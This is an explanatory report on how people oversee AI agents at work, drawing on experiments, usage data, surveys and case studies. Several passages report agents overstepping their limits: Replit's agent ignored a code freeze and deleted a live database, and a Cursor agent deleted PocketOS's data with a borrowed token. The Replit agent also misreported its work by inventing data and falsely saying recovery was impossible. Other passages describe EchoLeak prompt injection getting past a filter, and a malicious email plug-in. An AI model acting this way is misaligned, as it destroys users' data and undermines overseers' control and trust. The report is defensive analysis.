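*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

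Expertise made a similar difference among the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact rates are uncertain because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. This suggests that it matters more for a reviewer to know the work than to be used to the tool. For example, an accountant who rarely uses agents may be a better choice to check an agent's books than a frequent user with no accounting experience.

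People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

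*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of the participants consulted the AI, although this was optional. Automation bias may not explain the whole 14-point difference, because the comparison group received correct advice on the same cases. A physician who sensibly ignored the flawed advice would still have lacked help that the comparison group had. A third group working without AI would have made it possible to separate automation bias from the lack of correct advice.

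*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a larger simulation, with 223 health professionals, that does include a baseline without AI. Wrong AI recommendations lowered participants' accuracy below that baseline. The same review reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations for its answers don't reliably help. If this also holds for business agents, managers will be most inclined to accept the work they find hardest to check, such as a legal judgement outside their field.

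None of these experiments gave one group of reviewers less time than another, so they can't show how much worse people do under time pressure. The 12 interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment provide weaker evidence. Several people said that when they were in a hurry, they cared about finishing the task and stopped evaluating the AI's work. One said that when really busy, they might not notice they had stopped evaluating it.

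Checking an AI's work also takes effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), developers who read code with an AI assistant had a higher workload than those without one, because they had to understand the code and compare the AI's account with their own understanding. More experienced programmers read code more efficiently without the AI, but using it took as much extra attention from them as from less experienced programmers. A firm that appoints its best people as reviewers can expect them to catch more mistakes, but they may tire just as quickly as others.

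### Bainbridge's irony and the argument about agents

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described the difficulty of overseeing automated work in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. When a machine takes over the routine work, the operator has to watch it and step in when something goes wrong, but no longer practises the work every day and has less sense of what the process is doing. A better machine therefore leaves the operator less prepared for the rare emergencies they are there to handle.

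In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that a user has to pursue their own goal while also judging the agent's plan, its tools and the possible consequences of each action, and that the agent produces this material faster than anyone can read it. In their account, the user falls back on quick impressions, such as whether an explanation sounds fluent, and approves by habit. Gradually the user loses track of what the agent is doing and, because the agent now does the work, also loses the skill needed to judge it.

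Developers often train and evaluate models partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and simplified plans over work that would stand up to scrutiny. An agent might even learn which faults its overseer is unlikely to notice, and oversight would then get harder with each round of training.

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues reports no experiment of its own. Its most direct evidence about agents comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), an interview study of 17 experienced developers. Some of them assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, or that code was correct because it passed its tests. Passi worked on both papers, so the interview study isn't fully independent support for the position paper. Mitchell and colleagues also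 cite blog posts and an anonymous Reddit user who complained about babysitting an AI's output. The table compares their main claims with the evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite | Closest direct test with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent prompts wear down attention | Company documentation, interviews, personal accounts | Anthropic's experiment, in which refusals fell from about 17% to 5% |
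| Overseers lose track of what the system is doing | Automation research from the 1990s, interviews with developers | None that measures it; programmers missed most silent defects |
| Skills fade with long use | Studies of endoscopists, students and essay writers who used AI | None |
| Careless approvals make agents harder to oversee | Research on chatbots that flatter users, reasoning about how developers train models | None |

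The short-term claim is much better supported than the long-term ones. An accountant who stops doing accounts will plausibly get worse at checking them, since endoscopists and students who rely on AI show signs of something similar. But endoscopy software that points out growths does a much narrower job than an agent that keeps a firm's books. To test properly whether overseers get worse at checking, researchers would have to follow them for months and compare them with colleagues who still do the work themselves.

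Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, which doesn't fit a steady decline. Between the rounds, they had seen how their first three solutions performed. They didn't check more often afterwards, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement may have come from suspicion specific to an experiment, since one participant concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions". Still, people who find out what they missed can improve. Anthropic reported no such feedback for the testers in its study, and most managers who approve an agent's actions don't get it.

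Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The programmers' results give this argument some support, because those who often delegated work to agents caught no more defects than those who rarely did. But the sample of 36 people was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the experiment didn't follow anyone as they gained experience.

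### Tests of the proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and to how firms organise review. The software could prompt reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, or to state the assumption behind an approval. It could also group related actions so that reviewers see a complete piece of work. Firms could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the task without AI, and keep them separate from anyone who benefits when the work is approved. Firms could also plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them.

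In a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, measures that made people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but there were signs that people liked the more demanding versions less. If a firm gives its staff the choice, they may switch such safeguards off. The study tested an AI that advised on single decisions, which take less work to review than an agent's long series of actions.

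Directing attention to doubtful answers has also worked, at least for doctors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which were deliberately wrong in three cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three AI models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. If the three models make the same mistake as the model they rate, the light will be green for a wrong answer, which could make reviewers trust it more.

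Anthropic's figures suggest that even if reviewers took breaks to relieve fatigue, most dangerous commands would still get through. A break that completely restored a tester's attention would only return the catch rate for these commands to about 17%. Rotating reviewers after 50 prompts has the same limit. To do better, a firm would also have to change what it asks reviewers to look at, for example by sending them fewer prompts with more information in each.

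The evidence that training helps is modest. In the trial with 522 scientific reviewers, short training packages produced only small improvements. The Pakistani physicians did worse with flawed advice despite their 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm.

Airport security has long used canaries to test screeners, with software inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. For agents, the nearest evidence is on how reviewers perform after seeing an obvious failure. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If that holds more widely, an occasional reminder that agents fail will keep reviewers alert only briefly. But the 1 of 11 result comes from only six people, and seeing a failure that the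 software points out is different from learning that you missed one, which preceded the improvement between rounds.

Canaries, or planted errors, can also measure reviewers' attention, which is hard to measure in other ways. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who decide faster and faster while approving the same share of actions. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever the firm measures, for instance by leaving a prompt open before clicking. More intrusive measurements don't necessarily work better. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements and heart activity, and neither reliably indicated who would find a defect. A planted error measures attention more directly because the firm already knows what the reviewer should have found. To test whether reviewers notice illegal actions, someone who knows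 the law has to write the errors, and a reviewer who catches a missing safety certificate may still overlook an illegal price agreement.

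## What usage data, interviews and surveys show about oversight in firms

Experiments measure how many faults people catch when they are given work to check. Researchers have used product records, interviews and surveys to find out how often people look at an agent's work at all. Most of this evidence comes from programmers, who adopted agents early and whose tools record much of what they do.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

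Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) combines records of Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow in full, with a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that thousands of customers run on its models. The sample covers many more kinds of work, but Anthropic could only examine each call in isolation. Claude classified the tasks and actions because privacy limits kept staff from reading them.

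Claude Code users could switch from approval prompts to full auto-approval. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

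Auto-approval and interruptions can rise together because users who let the agent run can stop it only by interrupting, while those who approve every command can refuse a bad one and rarely need to interrupt. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring the work, though it accepts that they may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who trust agents may also be more likely to keep using the product, in which case part of the rise in auto-approval comes from who stayed rather than from users changing their habits.

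Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Users also interrupted because the agent was too slow or because they already had what they needed. If that share holds for experienced users, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a June study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each instruction sets off about ten actions on average, which would mean roughly one correction for every 350 actions. This estimate mixes averages from different groups of users, and nobody knows how many of the other actions were wrong.

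The agent also paused to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. But only 11% of its pauses were to get approval before acting. It most often paused to offer a choice between approaches, which helps the user get the result they want but doesn't necessarily prevent a harmful action.

People appeared to be involved in 87% of the tool calls that customers' agents made on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise less closely on the tasks where errors are probably hardest to spot.

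Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the example firm's agents would take 16 irreversible actions a day out of 2,000, few enough for one person to review carefully. The proportion would probably be higher for a purchasing agent, since nearly half the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where people can undo most changes.

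### Uses beyond programming

Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent of the tool calls. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, exaggerates, because about half the calls fell outside software engineering. Sampling by tool call also makes programming look more dominant than it is, since a programming agent may edit files hundreds of times while another agent sends a single meeting reminder.

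People increasingly use Claude Code for work other than coding. In the June study, writing and data analysis grew from about 10% of sessions in October 2025 to 20% in April 2026, while fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Outside software, the number of users grew fastest in management, sales and law. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

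This division of labour suits programming fairly well, because a developer can test a program by running it, even if the agent chose how to write it. It is riskier for a sales manager whose agent negotiates by email, because the agent also chooses what to tell the customer. Anthropic notes that checking work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as producing it, so people in those fields may be slower to hand over control.

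### Why people reject plans but approve prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. A plan usually describes the work in ordinary language before the agent starts, so users can compare the plan with what they wanted. An approval prompt shows one command, often mid-task, and the user may not know why the agent needs it.

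The two rates don't show that people review plans thirteen times as well as they review prompts. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, and most commands are harmless. A fair comparison would require known faults in both plans and prompts, but the experiment with 1,053 testers included them only in prompts.

Still, the gap suggests that a firm makes better use of people's attention by having them review plans and a few irreversible actions rather than every routine command. The plan can't be the only check, though, because an agent with an approved plan to negotiate could make up a competing quote.

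Many users had already stopped most of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Nearly all of them made the rule very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything. At some point, 62% had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

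Anthropic used these figures to promote its automated check, but they come from users' settings, so they are better evidence of what people do than survey answers would be. A company that tells its developers to approve each command can't assume that the developers still see the approval prompts.

### What developers say about their own oversight

Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for work at least weekly. Twelve worked at Microsoft, which employed the researchers and sells coding agents. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and let them define oversight in their own terms.

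Developers did much of the oversight work before the agent started. Some listed things it must never delete, kept a file of standing instructions, worked out a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones to test separately. Others used the default settings. Developers rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. When they did notice a problem, correcting the agent midway often failed, so they had to stop it and start again with a better instruction.

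These accounts fit poorly with Anthropic's conclusion that experienced users actively monitor their agents. The developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch, and people with longer tasks may behave differently. But a high interruption rate doesn't prove close monitoring, since a user who glances at the screen every ten minutes can also interrupt.

The developers did most of their checking at the end, using four shortcuts: they relied on the agent's plan, relied on test results, skimmed the agent's summaries, and trusted it in areas they didn't know. One developer read every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, decided that the code "looked legit", and shipped it. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when the answers matched. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems,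 because AI models often make the same mistakes.

The habit of trusting the plan also makes human review of plans less useful to a firm. If a developer approves a good plan and assumes the agent followed it, nobody finds out when it didn't.

Developers said they had only a superficial understanding of code they hadn't written. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Fixing an error created more work because the agent might alter other parts of the program, so the developer had to review everything again.

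The developers interviewed took shortcuts only on some of their work. One read and approved every line of code, because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Matching the depth of review to the stakes makes sense, but 17 interviews can't show how often developers judge the stakes correctly.

### Software output is outrunning review

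In most software teams, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the main program. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company roughly met the target by April 2026. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times.

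The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviewers still did more in total, because there were about 310 pull requests after the change for every 100 before it. On that scale, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. AI reviewers filled most of the gap, as their coverage grew from about 19% to 84%.

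This did not obviously lower quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews had not been preventing many reversals. Counting reversals also misses faults nobody has noticed yet, and He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

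Two larger datasets come from companies that sell software for measuring engineering work. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* covers 22,000 developers and compares each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton used Jellyfish data on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* summarises their results.

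| Data | Output | Review | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company (He and colleagues) | Pull requests at 3.1 times the earlier level | Load per reviewer doubled | Share of reversed changes flat |
| 22,000 developers (Faros) | Completed tasks up 34% | Median review time about five times as long; 31% more merges without review | Bugs per developer up 54% |
| 100,000 engineers (Jellyfish) | Lines of code up 30% | Average review time up from 7.0 to 10.5 days | No decline in an early version of the study |

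All three found more strain on review, but they disagree about defects, partly because they count them differently. In the Faros data, developers also completed 66% more epics (large pieces of work), so bugs per epic fell slightly. However, production incidents per pull request more than tripled, which higher output alone can't explain. Faros has no comparison group, so other changes in these organisations could have contributed. The Harvard results are mixed too, since TechRadar reports that AI-written code needed substantially more corrections.

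Changes written by agents also wait longer for review. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish news report, covers data from LinearB, another vendor, on 2.7 million pull requests, in which agents' changes waited more than five times as long as others. LinearB suggests this is partly because no particular person feels responsible for getting them approved. Even in the best-performing organisations, only 79% of agents' changes were in the product within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's.

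Much of the additional code never becomes a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared developers on GitHub before and after they adopted AI tools. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%. The researchers attribute the difference to the stages that still depend on people, including review. The numbers fit this explanation, but agents may also write longer code for the same result, which would increase lines of code without creating more to release. The researchers' centres at Wharton and in Chicago helped to fund the work, and Microsoft supplied usage data.

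### What reviewers say about the extra work

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), a team of Microsoft researchers, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at the large software company where they worked. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Nearly half said their reviews were now more often less thorough than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. One interviewee said, "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review."

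Reviewers also get less help from the person who submitted the change. About half said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify their own code. Some interviewees used to read a trusted colleague's work more quickly, but no longer could because they didn't know how much of it the colleague had examined.

Many reviewers use AI themselves, and 78% of those asked said it had improved the quality of their reviews. Yet people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. People with the longest queues have the most reason to try AI review, so this doesn't show that it makes the problem worse. Only 9% of the developers invited took part, and those who found reviewing frustrating may have been more inclined to answer.

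Vendors' surveys report similar problems but deserve more caution. Harness, which sells software delivery tools, found that 81% of developers spent more time on code review since adopting AI, according to ITPro's *AI might help speed up software development*. New Relic, which sells tools for monitoring live software, surveyed 200 technology leaders, according to Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026).

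According to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026), most teams in the New Relic survey often released AI-written code without checking it line by line. The leaders surveyed rated this code above their own staff's work, although a large majority of their organisations had suffered a production failure tied to AI code within six months. About three in ten reported new security flaws, and a similar share reported compliance problems. New Relic sells monitoring, so it benefits from the survey's conclusion that companies need better monitoring. The contrast between the ratings and the failures is still informative, because code that reads well can pass a quick review and then fail in use.

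The Indian Express' *The big bang*, a reprinted *New York Times* story, describes a financial services company that went from 25,000 lines of code a month to 250,000 and built up a backlog of a million lines awaiting review, equal to four months of output at the new rate. These much-quoted figures also come from an interested party, the head of StackHawk, a security start-up that was working with the company.

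### What firms say about governance

Outside software, most of the evidence comes from what managers say. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) is the most widely quoted survey. Deloitte, which advises companies on AI, questioned 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025. It found that 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years and 21% had a mature model for governing them.

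Comparing these two numbers overstates the gap at the time, because one describes future plans and the other describes current arrangements. Accounting Today's *Many expect to use AI agents* also reports that 23% of the companies already used agents at least moderately, close to the 21% with mature governance, though these may not be the same companies. The survey is now more than a year old, so it can't show whether governance has kept up as more firms carried out their plans.

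Deloitte's report gives the 21% as a share of all companies, but its press release gives it as a share of those that plan to deploy agents. If the press release is right, only about 16% of all the companies surveyed both planned to use agents and had mature governance.

The executives in Deloitte's survey rated their own governance, and they may have understood "mature" differently. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* lists what Deloitte considers missing at firms without mature governance: limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring, and records that let someone trace an agent's actions. A company can formally have all three without anyone reading the records.

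A 2025 academic survey of people who build agents, by Pan and colleagues, had more reassuring results. According to Anthropic's summary, it found that agents in production tended to be simple and supervised by humans. This is consistent with Anthropic's own estimate that a person was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls. Both the survey and the estimate cover agents that predate the long-running systems of late 2026.

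Even a firm that follows its policy may get less oversight than the policy suggests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment, and this share held steady while the volume tripled. A manager there could truthfully report in a survey that people reviewed 68% of the changes. Some of those silent approvals surely followed a careful reading, but the company's records look the same when someone approves a change without opening it.

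## Reported failures in firms that used agents

Firms' records rarely show whether an approval was careful, but after a public failure someone usually has to explain which check was in place and why it didn't work. Two of the best-documented cases involve agents that deleted live data. In others, professional reviewers missed made-up references, or outsiders found a way to use an assistant or its plug-in against its users.

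### A code freeze the agent could ignore

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent, which writes programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

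The agent could reach these records because Replit used the same database for development and for the live app, which Lemkin hadn't realised. When some of its queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that erased the data.

The freeze was only an instruction, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it, though SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. On July 20 Lemkin tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

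After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could still recover. The technology news site The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as covering database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, so it may have been guessing. But Lemkin had already caught it inventing data and reports that covered up bugs, so he had good reason to doubt it. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim.

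The rollback worked, so the lasting loss was mostly time. Replit responded by separating the development and production databases, and it now gives each published app its own production database. This is the most useful change, because it would have protected the live data even from an agent that ignored every warning. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr doubts that this mode is a real freeze.

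### A token that reached the live system

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane) gives the founder's account of a failure at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The company had a separate test environment. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task there when a login failed. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds.

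PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, its cloud provider. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which one to pick, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Either way, the separation between test and live systems failed because the agent had access to a credential for both.

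Railway's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that a customer could undo them, but the interface that programs use did not. A support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), shows another customer asking to recover data lost through that interface on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation said. Nobody in the thread mentions an agent. Anyone using the interface could therefore lose data this way, though an agent that acts quickly and on guesses was more likely to.

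The backups were in the same volume as the data and disappeared with it. The newest separate copy was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter whose bookings they couldn't find. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had violated "every principle" it was given. Many reports called this a confession. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is true. The rule the agent quoted covered only destructive commands in Git, a system for tracking changes to code, so it didn't literally forbid deleting a storage volume. A deployer who writes such rules has to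 think of each dangerous action in advance.

Railway recovered the data within about three days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs and also delayed the deletion of backups. But in August, Railway still warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. A customer with no other copy may have only two days to notice a mistaken deletion.

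### A government report with invented references

In 2025 Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. After the department published the report in July, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

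Deloitte had used a generative AI tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but disclosed this only in the corrected version that October. Nothing published about the case suggests that an agent wrote the report by itself. The tool produced text, and Deloitte's staff decided what to include. Deloitte never publicly said that the tool had caused the errors, although language models are known to invent references.

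Two organisations could have checked the references before publication, and looking up a book title takes a few minutes. The report may have passed because each reference looked normal and came from a firm the department trusted. Rudge noticed partly because one invented book was attributed to a colleague who worked in a different field. A reviewer who didn't know the colleague's work would have had to look up each reference to find the same fault.

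Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee and replaced the faulty references. The department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed. That may be true if they rested on interviews and tests of the system, but a reader of the first version could reasonably have thought that the references supported the argument. If a report's conclusions stay the same after its sources turn out not to exist, readers need to know what did support them.

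### Fabricated citations in court

An Oregon federal court rejected a similar correction in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. A lawyer had deleted fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law they were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up. Penalties and fees came to about $110,000, the largest sum for a US lawyer in a database of such cases kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist.

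The database listed 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184 cases worldwide, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The total had tripled in less than ten months.

AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that most of these people were using chatbots. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about agents that act on their own, though they do show how people treat finished text. Someone asks for cases that support an argument, the model generates plausible case names and numbers, and the person files them without looking them up.

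The problem also occurs with specialised products. Of the 117 entries for US lawyers that name a tool, Vaquill found that about 57 list ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 list a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. Most of the 587 entries don't include which tool the lawyer used.

The person who signs a filing is the first check on it, but many signers have no legal training. In the US, 885 entries concern people who represented themselves. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that the self-represented share in Canada is 83%. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of the Quebec Superior Court, said in August that filings by people representing themselves had become better written but contained more fictitious references, which courts now have to check one by one.

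Judges can miss fabricated material too, and a second reader adds little when each reader assumes the other has looked up the cases. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal judge whose order cited a nonexistent decision and statements from nonexistent people. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the judge said the draft should never have been filed. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out a later order in the case and reassigned the case. In a Georgia case in Charlotin's database, both the prosecutor and the judge relied on material that AI had fabricated. The state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

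The usual penalty is small. Among the 158 US lawyer entries that list a sum of money, the median was $3,000. In Canada, 77% of the proceedings reviewed ended with only a warning or no recorded sanction. Courts have also reduced penalties when people were candid. One appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

### How outsiders can mislead an agent

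In the cases so far, the fault began inside the firm or its tools, but an outsider can also cause one through prompt injection. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. A person would usually realize that instructions on a supplier's web page carry no authority.

How serious this is depends on what else the agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent reads material from strangers, has access to private data and can send information out. Instructions hidden in the material could then make the agent send the data to an attacker. An agent that only compares public prices has little to leak, but if it also keeps customer addresses and writes to suppliers, one hidden sentence could expose the whole list. Even without private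 data, a hijacked purchasing agent might order from the wrong company.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a related question, the assistant could retrieve the email along with company documents, follow the instructions and pass confidential information to the attacker.

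Microsoft had a filter to detect such emails, but the researchers' version got past it. The company fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak was a proven weakness in a real product, but there is no known theft. Copilot was answering questions and did not need to take further actions. An agent with a payment tool would give an attacker more ways to cause harm.

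An approval prompt would have helped little, because the employee had asked an ordinary question and received an answer. The hostile text came in through a search the employee did not see.

### A plug-in that copied every email

Plug-ins can also be dangerous when the model does nothing wrong. In September 2025, Koi Security found that postmark-mcp, a plug-in that agents used to send messages through the commercial email service Postmark, was secretly sending a copy of each email to an outside address. The plug-in was made by an independent developer, not Postmark, who had published fifteen versions that worked normally before adding the copying in an update.

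The plug-in had access to whatever a company sent through it, which might include invoices, customer details and password-reset links. Most users had no check on it except its record of working well. They trusted one version and then the next, which their software could install without anyone reading the changes.

A manager who approved each email would also have missed this, because the agent's draft would show the right text and recipient, and the plug-in added the extra address afterwards. The email still reached the customer, so neither the sender nor the customer had a reason to complain.

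Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected. This is a rough guess based on 1,500 downloads a week and the assumption that about one in five were in active use. No one has published a count of the copied emails. The developer removed the plug-in from the public library, but this did not delete it from companies' computers. Each user had to uninstall it and replace any passwords that the emails had exposed.

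A legitimate plug-in can also give attackers a way into a company. *AI Agents*, an article by the security vendor Kiteworks, describes a breach at the website host Vercel that was disclosed in April 2026. Attackers compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool, then used the access a Vercel employee had given it to enter Vercel's internal systems. A firm would not discover a break-in at a plug-in's supplier by examining the plug-in's code.

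### Recurring causes

The person running the agent noticed the problem first in only two of these six cases, both of them deletions.

| Case | Check in place | Who noticed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | An instruction to change nothing | Lemkin, when he returned to the app |
| PocketOS | Rules in the agent's instructions | The founder, within minutes |
| Deloitte report | The firm's and the department's own review | An academic, after publication |
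| Court filings | The signer's duty to check sources | Usually a judge or an opposing lawyer |
| EchoLeak | A filter for hidden instructions | Outside security researchers |
| Email plug-in | Trust in earlier versions | An outside security company |

A missing database stops people from working, so someone looks for the cause. An invented reference or a copied email doesn't interrupt anyone's work, and most firms can't count on an academic or a security researcher to examine their documents. Faults like these are therefore likely to last longer, even though a reviewer could find many of them with simple checks.

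Excess permission made several of the failures much worse. If the PocketOS token had covered only web addresses, the agent could have made the same bad decision without deleting anything. Limiting access in this way, known as least privilege, doesn't require a more careful agent. But someone has to know what each token can do, and Crane says PocketOS didn't know.

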